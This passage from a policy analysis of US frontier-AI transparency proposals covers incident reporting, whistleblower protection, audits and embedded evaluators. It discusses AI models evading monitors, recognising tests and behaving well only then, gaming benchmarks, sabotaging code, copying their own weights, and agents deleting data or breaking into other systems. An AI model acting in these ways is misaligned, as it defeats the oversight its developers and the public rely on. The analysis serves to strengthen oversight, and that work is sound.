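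Standard formats address another part of the problem. A company can answer a general question vaguely, but if a form has a box for the number of test runs, the company must fill in the number, leave the box visibly empty, or lie. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Bloomberg Government that H.R. 8094 would help standardize what companies now document in their own ways. Some evidence suggests that detailed questions lead companies to disclose more. When the Transparency Index first asked companies to answer its 100 indicators directly, in 2024, the companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 of them. But those companies had agreed to take part, and reluctant ones might behave differently.

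Penalties for false statements deter lying if someone can discover the lie. The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit would help with that, at least for large developers. The penalties would do much less without required fields, because a company could avoid punishment by being vague. The July text includes the penalties but leaves the fields to the Under Secretary's discretion.

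## Confidential reports to government and disclosures by employees

A transparency report describes a model at release. Safety researchers also want to know what went wrong later and what companies are doing with unreleased models. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, most of that information would go confidentially to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and researchers would get at most a yearly summary.

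### How the reporting channel would work

The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to set up a confidential channel for reports of critical safety incidents, such as stolen model weights or loss of control of a model. A report would have to give the incident's date, explain why the event qualifies, and state whether it involved a model in internal use. The Under Secretary could add requirements by regulation, but the text the House received in July doesn't specifically require the model's name, the cause of the incident or what the developer did about it.

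The bill's definition of an incident is broader than California's. Under SB 53, unauthorized access to weights and loss of control count only if they lead to death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition, so a company would have to report stolen weights even if no one had used them yet.

The bill doesn't define "loss of control". The incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face would probably qualify, since AI agents reportedly broke into another company's systems. A coding agent that deletes a customer's database against instructions is a less clear case.

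A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The 72 hours would start when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer would have 24 hours to report it to a law enforcement agency.

The 72-hour rule applies "except as provided" in the 24-hour rule, so a company could argue that once it had called the FBI, it no longer had to tell the Under Secretary. The sponsors probably didn't intend this, because the Under Secretary's records would then lack the most urgent cases. A sentence requiring both reports would remove the ambiguity.

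At least every three months, large frontier developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of their assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A developer could propose a different schedule in writing, and the Under Secretary could accept it if it was reasonable.

These summaries matter because a company might use a new model for months to write code and run experiments before it has to publish a transparency report. But the bill doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so one company could send 40 pages of test results while another sends a paragraph saying it found the risk acceptable. The Under Secretary could set a format, and the topics Charnock and colleagues proposed for disclosure (capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance) would be a good start.

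### Near misses and incidents a developer should have known about

The July text bases the duty to report on what a developer has learned, so a developer that doesn't monitor its models would have little to report and would look safer than a careful competitor that found and reported ten incidents. The revised bill, as Trahan's office summarized it on 19 November, would extend the duty to incidents that a developer should have known about. That would reduce the advantage of not monitoring, although regulators would still have to establish what a reasonable monitoring system would have caught.

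The revisions also cover near misses, events that could have become serious incidents but did not. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the discussion draft from June, partly covered these by counting any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures" as a critical safety incident, whether or not harm followed. The July bill dropped that item. A reasonable argument for dropping it is that users get past the safety filters of popular chatbots every day, and a literal reading would have required a report each time.

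Near-miss reports may be the most useful ones for researchers, because serious incidents are too rare to reveal much statistically. Suppose the industry has two serious incidents a year and a new safeguard halves that rate. If incidents occur independently, researchers would need almost 12 years of records from before the change, and as many from after it, to distinguish the improvement from chance with 95 percent confidence. If there were 200 near misses a year and the safeguard halved those too, about six weeks of records on each side would be enough. Researchers can use near misses in place of serious incidents only if the two have similar causes, which they would have to check.

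A lot therefore depends on how the full text defines a near miss. A workable definition might cover cases in which all but one safeguard failed, or in which only luck prevented a critical safety incident. It would exclude routine attempts to get around a filter but include an agent that obtained the credentials to copy its own weights and stopped because a server was down.

### What researchers would see

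By 1 January 2028, and every year after that, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President a report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the report. Congress often makes such reports public, but researchers would have no right to see this one. The bill limits the report to critical safety incidents, so it would leave out the quarterly summaries on internal use.

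Aggregation would remove most of the information researchers could use. A statement that developers reported 14 incidents in 2028, nine of them involving internal use, would not show whether the nine had a common cause or whether one company accounted for all of them. There are also so few frontier developers that if the report described an incident in any detail, people who follow the industry could often guess the company. Officials worried about this might publish little more than totals.

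Members of the public could also file incident reports. A researcher who saw a model evade its developer's controls could tell the government without the company's permission. (Telling the company about a flaw carries separate legal risks.) But officials "shall" review each report from a developer and only "may" review those from the public. The annual report covers only incidents that the Under Secretary has reviewed, so if no one reviewed the researcher's report, the totals would omit the incident.

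Treating the two differently has a practical basis, because more than a billion people use AI and an open form would attract many complaints about rude or mistaken chatbots. A better way to handle the volume would be to require officials to acknowledge every report and review any that included logs or steps for reproducing the problem. The annual report could also give the number of public reports received, reviewed and confirmed, which would at least show whether officials were reading them.

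Other federal proposals for incident reporting also direct reports mainly to the government. A House Republican introduced a bill in June requiring developers to report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). In a statement on Capitol Releases, Congressman Moran said his own legislation would give the government "the information needed to act quickly". The need to act quickly is a good reason to keep reports confidential at first, but not to withhold them from researchers permanently.

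### What AI could borrow from cars and aircraft

Two older US systems give researchers much more information. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver-assistance systems. It publishes a file that lists each crash separately, including the company, vehicle, date and severity of any injuries. NHTSA also publishes complaints from vehicle owners, with personal details removed.

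Aviation has a reporting system designed for near misses. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others voluntarily report errors and hazards. NASA removes identifying details and puts reports in a public database. People have a reason to report their own mistakes because the FAA generally won't penalize them for unintentional violations they report within ten days, with exceptions for crimes and accidents, and because NASA, which receives the reports, has no power to punish them.

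| | NHTSA crash reports | Aviation Safety Reporting System | FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies, by order | Aviation workers, voluntarily | Developers must; the public may |
| Near misses | No | Yes | No; the November revisions add them |
| What researchers get | An entry for each crash, naming the company | Individual accounts without names | Yearly totals, if someone publishes them |
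| Incentive to be candid | Penalties for not reporting | Limited protection from penalties | Penalties for not reporting |

The most valuable feature to copy is a separate entry for each event. An AI incident file could give the date, the type of incident, whether the model was being used internally, which safeguards failed and how the developer found out. Researchers could then group incidents by cause, which they cannot do with yearly totals. A standard form would also make it harder for companies to leave out awkward details.

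AI would also benefit from a protected reporting channel like NASA's, run by a body without enforcement powers. An engineer who left an agent with too much access might admit it to that body but not to an office that could fine the company. CAISI could be a candidate if it stayed separate from enforcement.

NHTSA's crash file also doesn't include how far each company's vehicles drove, so a company with more crashes may simply have more cars on the road. Similarly, an AI company with 30 incidents in 10 million agent sessions would have a lower incident rate than one with 10 incidents in 1 million. Developers should therefore report how much people and agents used each model as well as the number of incidents. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the description of a crash as confidential business information, which can leave researchers with the date and the damage but no explanation.

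Publishing AI reports can be riskier than publishing transport reports. A full account of how a model gave useful help with a biological weapon might show readers how to repeat it, whereas reading about a car crash doesn't teach anyone how to cause one. Some AI reports would therefore need to omit the method, and others would have to wait until the developer had fixed the weakness, but neither is a good reason to withhold every report.

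### Secret reports on automated AI research

Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed more demanding confidential reporting in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, its blueprint for a federal law. The proposal focuses on the automation of AI research and development, meaning the use of AI systems to write code, run experiments and do the other work that produces new AI systems. It would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

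These developers would file a report with the government every quarter. If they discovered a material change in how automated their research was, they would report it within four business days. The main figures would be ones an examiner could check, such as the share of computing power devoted to autonomous work. Developers could add their own estimates, such as the hours of human research that AI replaced, but only as a supplement.

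The reports would also cover human oversight. ARI would ask whether people can and do step in before AI output enters the research process, whether the volume and speed of the work allow real review, whether supervisors have enough information to verify safety, and whether the review rules keep people in control. Developers would report the share of AI output that a human examined.

A regulator could learn a lot from that last figure. Suppose AI agents make 40,000 changes to a company's code in a week, staff review a random 2 percent of them, and 10 of the changes contain hidden sabotage. The reviewers would have about an 18 percent chance of looking at any of the 10, and they might not recognize the sabotage if they did. The company could accurately state that humans review its agents' code, but the regulator could see from the 2 percent figure how little protection that review gave.

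ARI gives three reasons for singling out automated research. It could speed up progress in every other dangerous area, perhaps faster than regulators can update their standards. Human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows, so reporting will be harder to set up later. And people disagree about whether AI systems that improve AI will cause runaway progress or stall, but companies hold the evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

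Most of the filings would stay secret. Developers would publish summaries only of the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish an aggregate report every year. The case for secrecy is fairly strong. Competitors, including foreign ones, would learn a good deal about a company's strategy from the share of computing power it gives to autonomous research. Publishing the figures as they came in might also encourage a race, because a company that learned a rival had automated half its research might hurry to do the same. Companies may also be more candid in a confidential filing, particularly as ARI would not penalize them for a truthful disclosure alone.

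Secrecy is a serious drawback, however, for ARI's third reason. Whether automated research leads to runaway progress is a scientific question, and it would be odd to collect the best evidence and then keep it from most of the scientists who could analyze it. The government would rely on a small group of officials and contractors to interpret unfamiliar data, and outsiders could not point out their mistakes.

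ARI also modeled its filings on the quarterly and material-change reports that listed companies make to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those reports are public, and much of their usefulness comes from investors, journalists and short sellers studying them for errors. ARI's filings would follow a similar schedule, but most of those readers would not see them.

Congress could keep each filing confidential for a fixed period, then require its release with only the details that were still dangerous removed. This delay would answer much of the commercial objection. Because the field moves so quickly, two-year-old data on a company's use of computing power would be of little use to a competitor, but it would still help researchers measure how automation affects the pace of progress. Two years would be too long for timely warnings, so officials would still need to publish useful aggregate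 figures in the meantime.

### Protection for employees who speak up

All of these reports come from the companies themselves. If a company discarded the test runs in which its model tried to escape, its own staff would be the most likely to know. An employee who told the authorities could expose a misleading report that outside researchers would have no reason to doubt.

Section 113 of the June discussion draft in the U.S. House of Representatives would have protected current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation for reporting an "AI violation". They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General or Congress, or to a manager or colleague with authority to deal with it. They would need only a reasonable belief that a violation had occurred. The employer could not fire, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass them for reporting it.

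An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary had not made a final decision within 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and request a jury trial. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the case into arbitration first.

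The draft allows employees up to six years to sue in most cases, but they must first complain to the Labor Department. That complaint follows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives people only 90 days to complain. An employee who relied on the longer limit could lose the right to sue.

A larger weakness of Section 113 is that it defines an AI violation as only a violation of federal law or regulations related to AI. An employee who warned officials about a serious danger that broke no law would have no protection. Because federal law has so few rules about AI safety, the unprotected warnings could include some of the most important ones. The definition is not limited to catastrophic risks, though, so it would cover someone who reported that a résumé filter illegally marked down older applicants.

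The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that Sen. Chuck Grassley (R-Iowa) introduced in May 2025, has a better definition, though it has not become law. It resembles section 113 in most respects but also protects people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

In California, SB 53 already protects employees of frontier developers, but only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish or silence these employees for reporting, with reasonable cause, a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response. A data-center engineer who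 noticed that model weights had been stolen might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations but not warnings about dangers that break no law.

Federal law also protects some disclosures of trade secrets. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), enacted in 2016, no one can be held liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they can't recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who never received the notice.

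This immunity could cover an engineer who gave the Under Secretary internal test results showing that a transparency report was false. It would not stop the company from firing the engineer, and by its terms it applies only to trade secret law, so the company might still sue for breach of contract.

| | Section 113 (draft) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | SB 53 (California law) | 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) (federal law) |
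|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and contractors, current and former | Employees and contractors, current and former | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Any individual |
| Violations of law | Federal law related to AI | Federal law related to AI | SB 53 itself | Any suspected violation |
| Dangers that break no law | No | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes, if catastrophic | No |
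| Protection from retaliation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Protection for telling a researcher or reporter | No | No | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act as introduced omitted section 113. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no avenue for reporting a violation. That is slightly overstated, because an employee could report a critical safety incident through the channel open to the public. But that channel doesn't cover other violations, such as a misleading transparency report, and the bill would not protect the employee from being fired for using it.

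Trahan later joined Reps. Jan Schakowsky (D-Ill.) and Tom Kean Jr. (R-N.J.) in introducing a separate bill on 9 October to protect whistleblowers at workplaces under the FTC's jurisdiction, according to Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). That jurisdiction covers most commercial AI developers, so the bill could fill part of the gap.

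Congress could also restore section 113 to the FRONTIER Act, using the broader definition from the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. None of these measures would protect an employee who gave evidence directly to an independent researcher, and there is good reason for caution about such disclosures because an outsider may not be able to keep dangerous material secure. Researchers would benefit from a whistleblower's tip only if officials followed up on it and published what they found. Under ARI's blueprint, a whistleblower's disclosure could prompt the government to examine the developer. A law could also require officials to publish a summary of each completed examination.

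## Access for auditors and embedded evaluators

Transparency reports and incident reports contain only what a company chose to include. An auditor can examine the underlying records and might find, for instance, 20 discarded test runs in which a model tried to escape.

Section 4(c) of the FRONTIER Act as introduced would require compliance audits of large frontier developers. Section 5 would also require very large developers to be assessed by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

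### The two audits in the July bill

A large frontier developer would have to hire a compliance auditor by the deadline for publishing its framework, and again every year. The auditor's report would state whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, explain any material departure from it, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority.

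An IVO would work continuously and would cover models that the company uses only internally. The table lists the terms in the text the U.S. House of Representatives received in July.

| | Compliance audit, section 4(c) | IVO assessment, section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the developer follow its framework? | Do its measures reduce catastrophic risk enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
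| Who chooses | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | Developer; payment may not depend on the result | Developer, by implication; the section has no payment clause |
| What the developer must open | Records, staff, systems and unredacted documents, as reasonably necessary | The same, on request |
| Security limits the developer may set | On-site review, confidentiality, and limits on taking notes or copying | Reasonable limits, narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information |
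| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The same |

The access rights are similar, but the security limits could make the compliance audit much weaker. Some limits are sensible, because a laptop full of internal test results would be a target for thieves. But an auditor checking a claim that staff reviewed all 50,000 safety alerts in a year, for example, would want to run a script and save a sample. An auditor who couldn't take notes would struggle to do this or to show later how it reached its conclusion. An IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. Congress could improve the compliance audit by adding that duty and the "narrowly tailored" condition.

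Even the IVO's access is a little weaker than the sponsors suggest. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it as available "at any time", but the bill provides for "timely access upon request". A developer could take several days to grant each request without clearly breaking the law.

An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the company could not keep a bad result to itself. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have seven days to judge whether the fixes were adequate. If the IVO later decided that a favorable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to file a supplemental report. The compliance audit report would go to the developer, which would publish it. The bill has no similar process for responding to that report and sets no deadline for acting on the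 auditor's recommendations.

The IVO requirement could also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first one with room for a client was licensed. The requirement would never take effect if officials licensed no IVOs. If they used all 180 days and took another three months to license one, a developer might not need an IVO until about 21 months after enactment.

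### Why adequacy is harder to judge than compliance

A compliance auditor compares a company's written promises with records of what it did. If the company's framework requires tests before any internal use of a new model, the auditor can list the models and compare the date each was tested with the date staff first used it. The main weakness is that a company can pass by promising very little.

An IVO would have to decide whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 2 percent a year. It would take about 150 years without a catastrophe to show that with 95 percent confidence from the safety record alone. The IVO would therefore have to estimate the probability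 from indirect evidence, and two competent IVOs might reach very different figures.

A problem with the test itself is that the bill would tolerate more danger from a more valuable model. In the same example, it would accept a 1 percent yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, even if the people at risk were not the people who benefited.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" in ways the science cannot yet support. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, but wrote in a personal capacity. Companies do not usually make structured claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark, which tests whether a model behaves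 as its developer intends, may show only that the model learned in training to game the benchmark.

The bill's licensing rules take little account of this uncertainty. Before licensing an IVO, the Under Secretary would have to find that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" that the models it assessed achieved acceptable mitigation. No applicant could meet that standard today if it were read strictly, and a loose reading would exclude hardly anyone. It would be more realistic to require applicants to use the best available methods and state the limits of those methods.

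The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's license if a model it had verified turned out to fall short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule would give IVOs a good reason to be strict, but it might also encourage them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, making the serious ones harder to find.

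### What tests of a finished model miss

Much outside testing is behavioral, meaning testers give a model tasks and observe what it does. A May 2026 position paper argued that behavioral tests cannot verify the claims that AI governance now demands. The argument is strongest for claims about how a model would behave when it thinks no one is checking.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognizes 99.9 percent of tests as tests and behaves well in those. In 10,000 tests, it would fail to recognize only about ten, so the evaluator would have roughly a 90 percent chance of seeing no misbehavior. The evaluator might then report, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate was below 0.03 percent, when it was more than 30 times higher. Running more of the same tests would help only slowly, and the evaluator would not know how much to discount the results.

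Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two further reasons to look beyond the finished model. Some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, long before release, and many depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

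Apollo's alternative is to have evaluators check specific safety claims using evidence from inside the company. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the controls on itself or its successors:

- training did not reward subversion
- strong tests found no tendency toward it
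- the model never attempted it during internal use
- monitors would detect reasoning that pointed toward it

Behavioral tests are the main evidence only for the claim about testing. An evaluator would need training records to check the claim about rewards, usage logs for the claim about internal use, and the model's written reasoning for the claim about detection.

Testers also have to examine the harness, the software around a model that turns it into an agent. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman warned that a better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Testing the model alone might therefore underestimate what the agent can do.

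*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much assurance an audit provides. The lowest level involves audits of particular systems over a limited time, and the highest involves continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

The FRONTIER Act has no such scale. One IVO might spend a week reading documents and another six months examining training runs, and both might conclude that a company's mitigation was acceptable. Readers would have to compare the methods sections to see how the assessments differed. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for IVO assessments, and could use them to require IVOs to state the level of assurance in each report. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, praised the bill in July but wanted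 its sponsors to clarify some auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, from Lori Trahan's office.

### What companies allow voluntarily

Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the companies, examine some of this evidence. No federal law requires this access, so the terms come from private agreements.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes, six METR employees have company equipment and office space, and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture also evaluate Anthropic's models, but its other evaluators have less access than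 METR and more limited rights to publish.

Inside access to Anthropic allowed METR to produce an estimate that outsiders would have had great difficulty making from public documents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment, which took more than eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it said 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative.

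OpenAI's program is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, names four assessors, whose tasks Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out in more detail:

- Apollo Research will spend four months checking its four claims about subversion.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a separate test of OpenAI's monitoring.
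- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations detect problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects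 to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports the critics on the main point, since Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where its access was limited.

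Researchers can find serious problems even in short projects. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. A researcher using the public version of ChatGPT could not have discovered these problems. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs for its most capable models.

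### Rights to publish, redact and delay

Readers of an audit also need to know who had the last word on what it contained.

| Arrangement | Who publishes | Redactions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (voluntary) | METR; Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require them in preset categories | None reported |
| Apollo at OpenAI (voluntary) | Apollo | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request one |
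| Transluce at OpenAI (voluntary) | Transluce, on released models only | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other nonpublic information | OpenAI can request one |
| Compliance auditor, FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) | Developer | Developer makes them on listed grounds | Up to 30 days after the developer receives the report |
| IVO, FRONTIER Act as introduced (bill) | Developer | The same, with possible review by the Under Secretary | Up to 30 days after the developer receives the report |

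METR has the strongest position of the three embedded evaluators in the table. Under its agreement with Anthropic, Anthropic may redact several categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, according to a journalist's report (Sizov, 2026). Anthropic decides what falls within a category, but METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because a public complaint from METR would be embarrassing.

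Apollo and Transluce can also explain how OpenAI's restrictions affected their conclusions. But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them, though the public will not. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule protects against rumor, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether its employees' evidence is published.

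The case for delaying publication depends on the finding. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense when an evaluator finds a way to disable a monitor, because someone could use it before the monitor is repaired. Publishing a finding that a company skipped a promised test creates no such danger. A federal rule could allow delays only for exploitable weaknesses and set a maximum length.

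The FRONTIER Act's 30-day deadline is better than an open-ended right to request delays. But the bill is weaker than the voluntary agreements in one way, because the developer would publish the auditor's report and write the public summary. The bill's ban on false impressions covers only transparency reports, so a company could attach a favorable summary to a critical audit. The auditor should write the summary, or at least have the right to publish its own.

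### The White House Accord

The voluntary agreements are now also linked to federal policy. Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments dated 29 September 2026. Anthropic says the Accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord.

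Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the companies and their auditors may have to decide in the first contracts which questions the audits will address.

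The Accord could still bring auditors into companies that have had few or none. But because it is voluntary, a company could agree to a very narrow audit, or later end the arrangement, without breaking a statute. The revised FRONTIER Act would guarantee access by law and let the government assign the evaluators.

### Independence when the developer chooses and pays

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never asks it to be. Under the July bill, a developer could replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

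Embedded evaluators who take no fee avoid part of this problem, but they still depend on the company for access. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Transluce is accepting only computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to check Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them.

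Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic compares its arrangement to resident bank examiners, but those examiners work for the government and a bank cannot dismiss them. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticize it is less convincing. In an October review, METR called part of Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", even though its best guess was that Anthropic was right to consider the risk low. The larger problem is that even if one company's evaluator is good and willing to criticize it, another company can choose a worse one.

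There are different concerns about other evaluators. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work resembles contract work for OpenAI and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly turned down. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so it benefits commercially when customers trust the technology. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that some evaluators have also faced political attacks over their ties to the effective altruism movement.

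Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could not hire a compliance auditor if either had a financial interest in the other, and could not make payment depend on the audit's result. For IVOs, the Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest, disclosure of funding and checks on staff. To get a license, an IVO would have to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, and it would lose the license if a change compromised that independence. Accenture might find this requirement hard to meet. A small nonprofit that recruits from AI companies might too, depending on how officials interpreted "independence".

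None of these rules would stop a developer from choosing a lenient IVO. Suppose five licensed IVOs would detect a particular flaw with probabilities of 90, 80, 70, 60 and 30 percent. If the government assigned one at random, the chance of detection would be 66 percent. A developer that knew which IVO was weakest could choose it and reduce that chance to 30 percent, without paying a bribe or breaking a conflict-of-interest rule.

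Evidence from pollution audits supports assigning auditors rather than letting companies choose them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there usually chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. Auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

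The lesson applies only partly to AI, because an inspector can remeasure smoke but cannot directly measure the probability of a catastrophe. Rechecks would work best on factual matters, such as whether a company ran a test or monitored all its agents. The July bill would already let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. Combining those rechecks with the revised bill's power to assign evaluators would reproduce much of the Gujarat system.

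Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation, and aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators. Congress could fill this gap with a central fund, charging developers a fee and having the government pay the auditors. The registration fees in the July bill could not pay for this, because they cover only the cost of running the register.

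Liability would do little to keep IVOs careful. The July bill would protect a licensed IVO from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim could prove that the IVO's willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Without some protection, few organizations would accept the work, since a single claim could bankrupt them. But the penalties in section 5 apply only to developers, so a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its license.

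The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, would review the IVO market every year. Its reports would cover the number of IVOs, their capacity, barriers to entry and any threats to their independence from the AI industry, and would recommend changes. The reports could reveal patterns, such as developers repeatedly switching to the same lenient IVO. But the first would be due a year after enactment, probably before most IVOs had assessed anyone. Congress should also extend the review to compliance auditors, who are currently left out and would have no license that could be revoked.

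### Audits and open research

Auditors answer set questions, so they do not replace open research. An auditor who came across evidence that a model gave older patients poor medical advice might not have the time or the contractual freedom to follow it up.

Auditors also ask readers to trust judgments based on evidence that others cannot see. In most sciences, people find mistakes by repeating the work or criticizing the method, and Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone must rely on opaque judgment. Transluce similarly says its own program cannot replace public forms of transparency and oversight.

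Under the July bill, an IVO seeking a license would have to submit a plan describing its benchmarks, metrics and methods, but no one would have to publish it. Congress could make audits more useful to outside researchers, without exposing company secrets, by requiring publication of the plan with dangerous details removed. Academics could then test the same methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download, and show where the methods fail.

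## Access for independent researchers

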